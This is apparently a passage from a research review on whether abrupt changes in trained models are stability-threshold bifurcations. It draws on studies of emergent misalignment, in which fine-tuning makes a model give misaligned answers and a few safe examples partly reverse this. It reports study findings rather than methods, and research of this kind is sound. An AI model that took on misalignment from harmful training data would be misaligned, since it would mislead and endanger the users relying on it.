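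Reversing emergent misalignment takes different training data. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and the model then resisted renewed misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The direction of change therefore depended on the examples, including their length, and did not involve a learning-rate threshold.

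### The case for and against threshold models of behavior

Farid calls abrupt changes in what a model can do the training-time counterpart of a bifurcation. The edge of stability gives this view some support, because a one-line calculation can predict the stability threshold of a network with many thousands of weights, and the network's sharpness approaches that threshold without anyone adjusting it. Concepts such as multipliers and slow recovery apply to any smooth iterated system, so it is reasonable to look for thresholds in behavior too. Threshold neurons are a case where a change in the learned function coincides with a stability limit.

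The opposing argument is that the edge of stability is a threshold only for the optimizer. The calculation uses the learning rate and the curvature of the training loss, and neither determines how a model responds to a particular prompt. Even during training, a larger learning rate can change behavior gradually, for example by increasing forgetting in fine-tuned language models. A threshold model of behavior would need its own control variable, such as the number of harmful training examples, and a derivation or measurement of the value at which the old behavior becomes unstable.

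Farid calls a loss spike a bifurcation only when a parameter has been shown to cross a stability threshold. Rubin and colleagues come close to meeting this standard for grokking by deriving a first-order phase transition in a solvable two-layer model. For emergent misalignment, the evidence for the reported transition is changes in answers and in training signals, and Rao and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the signals.
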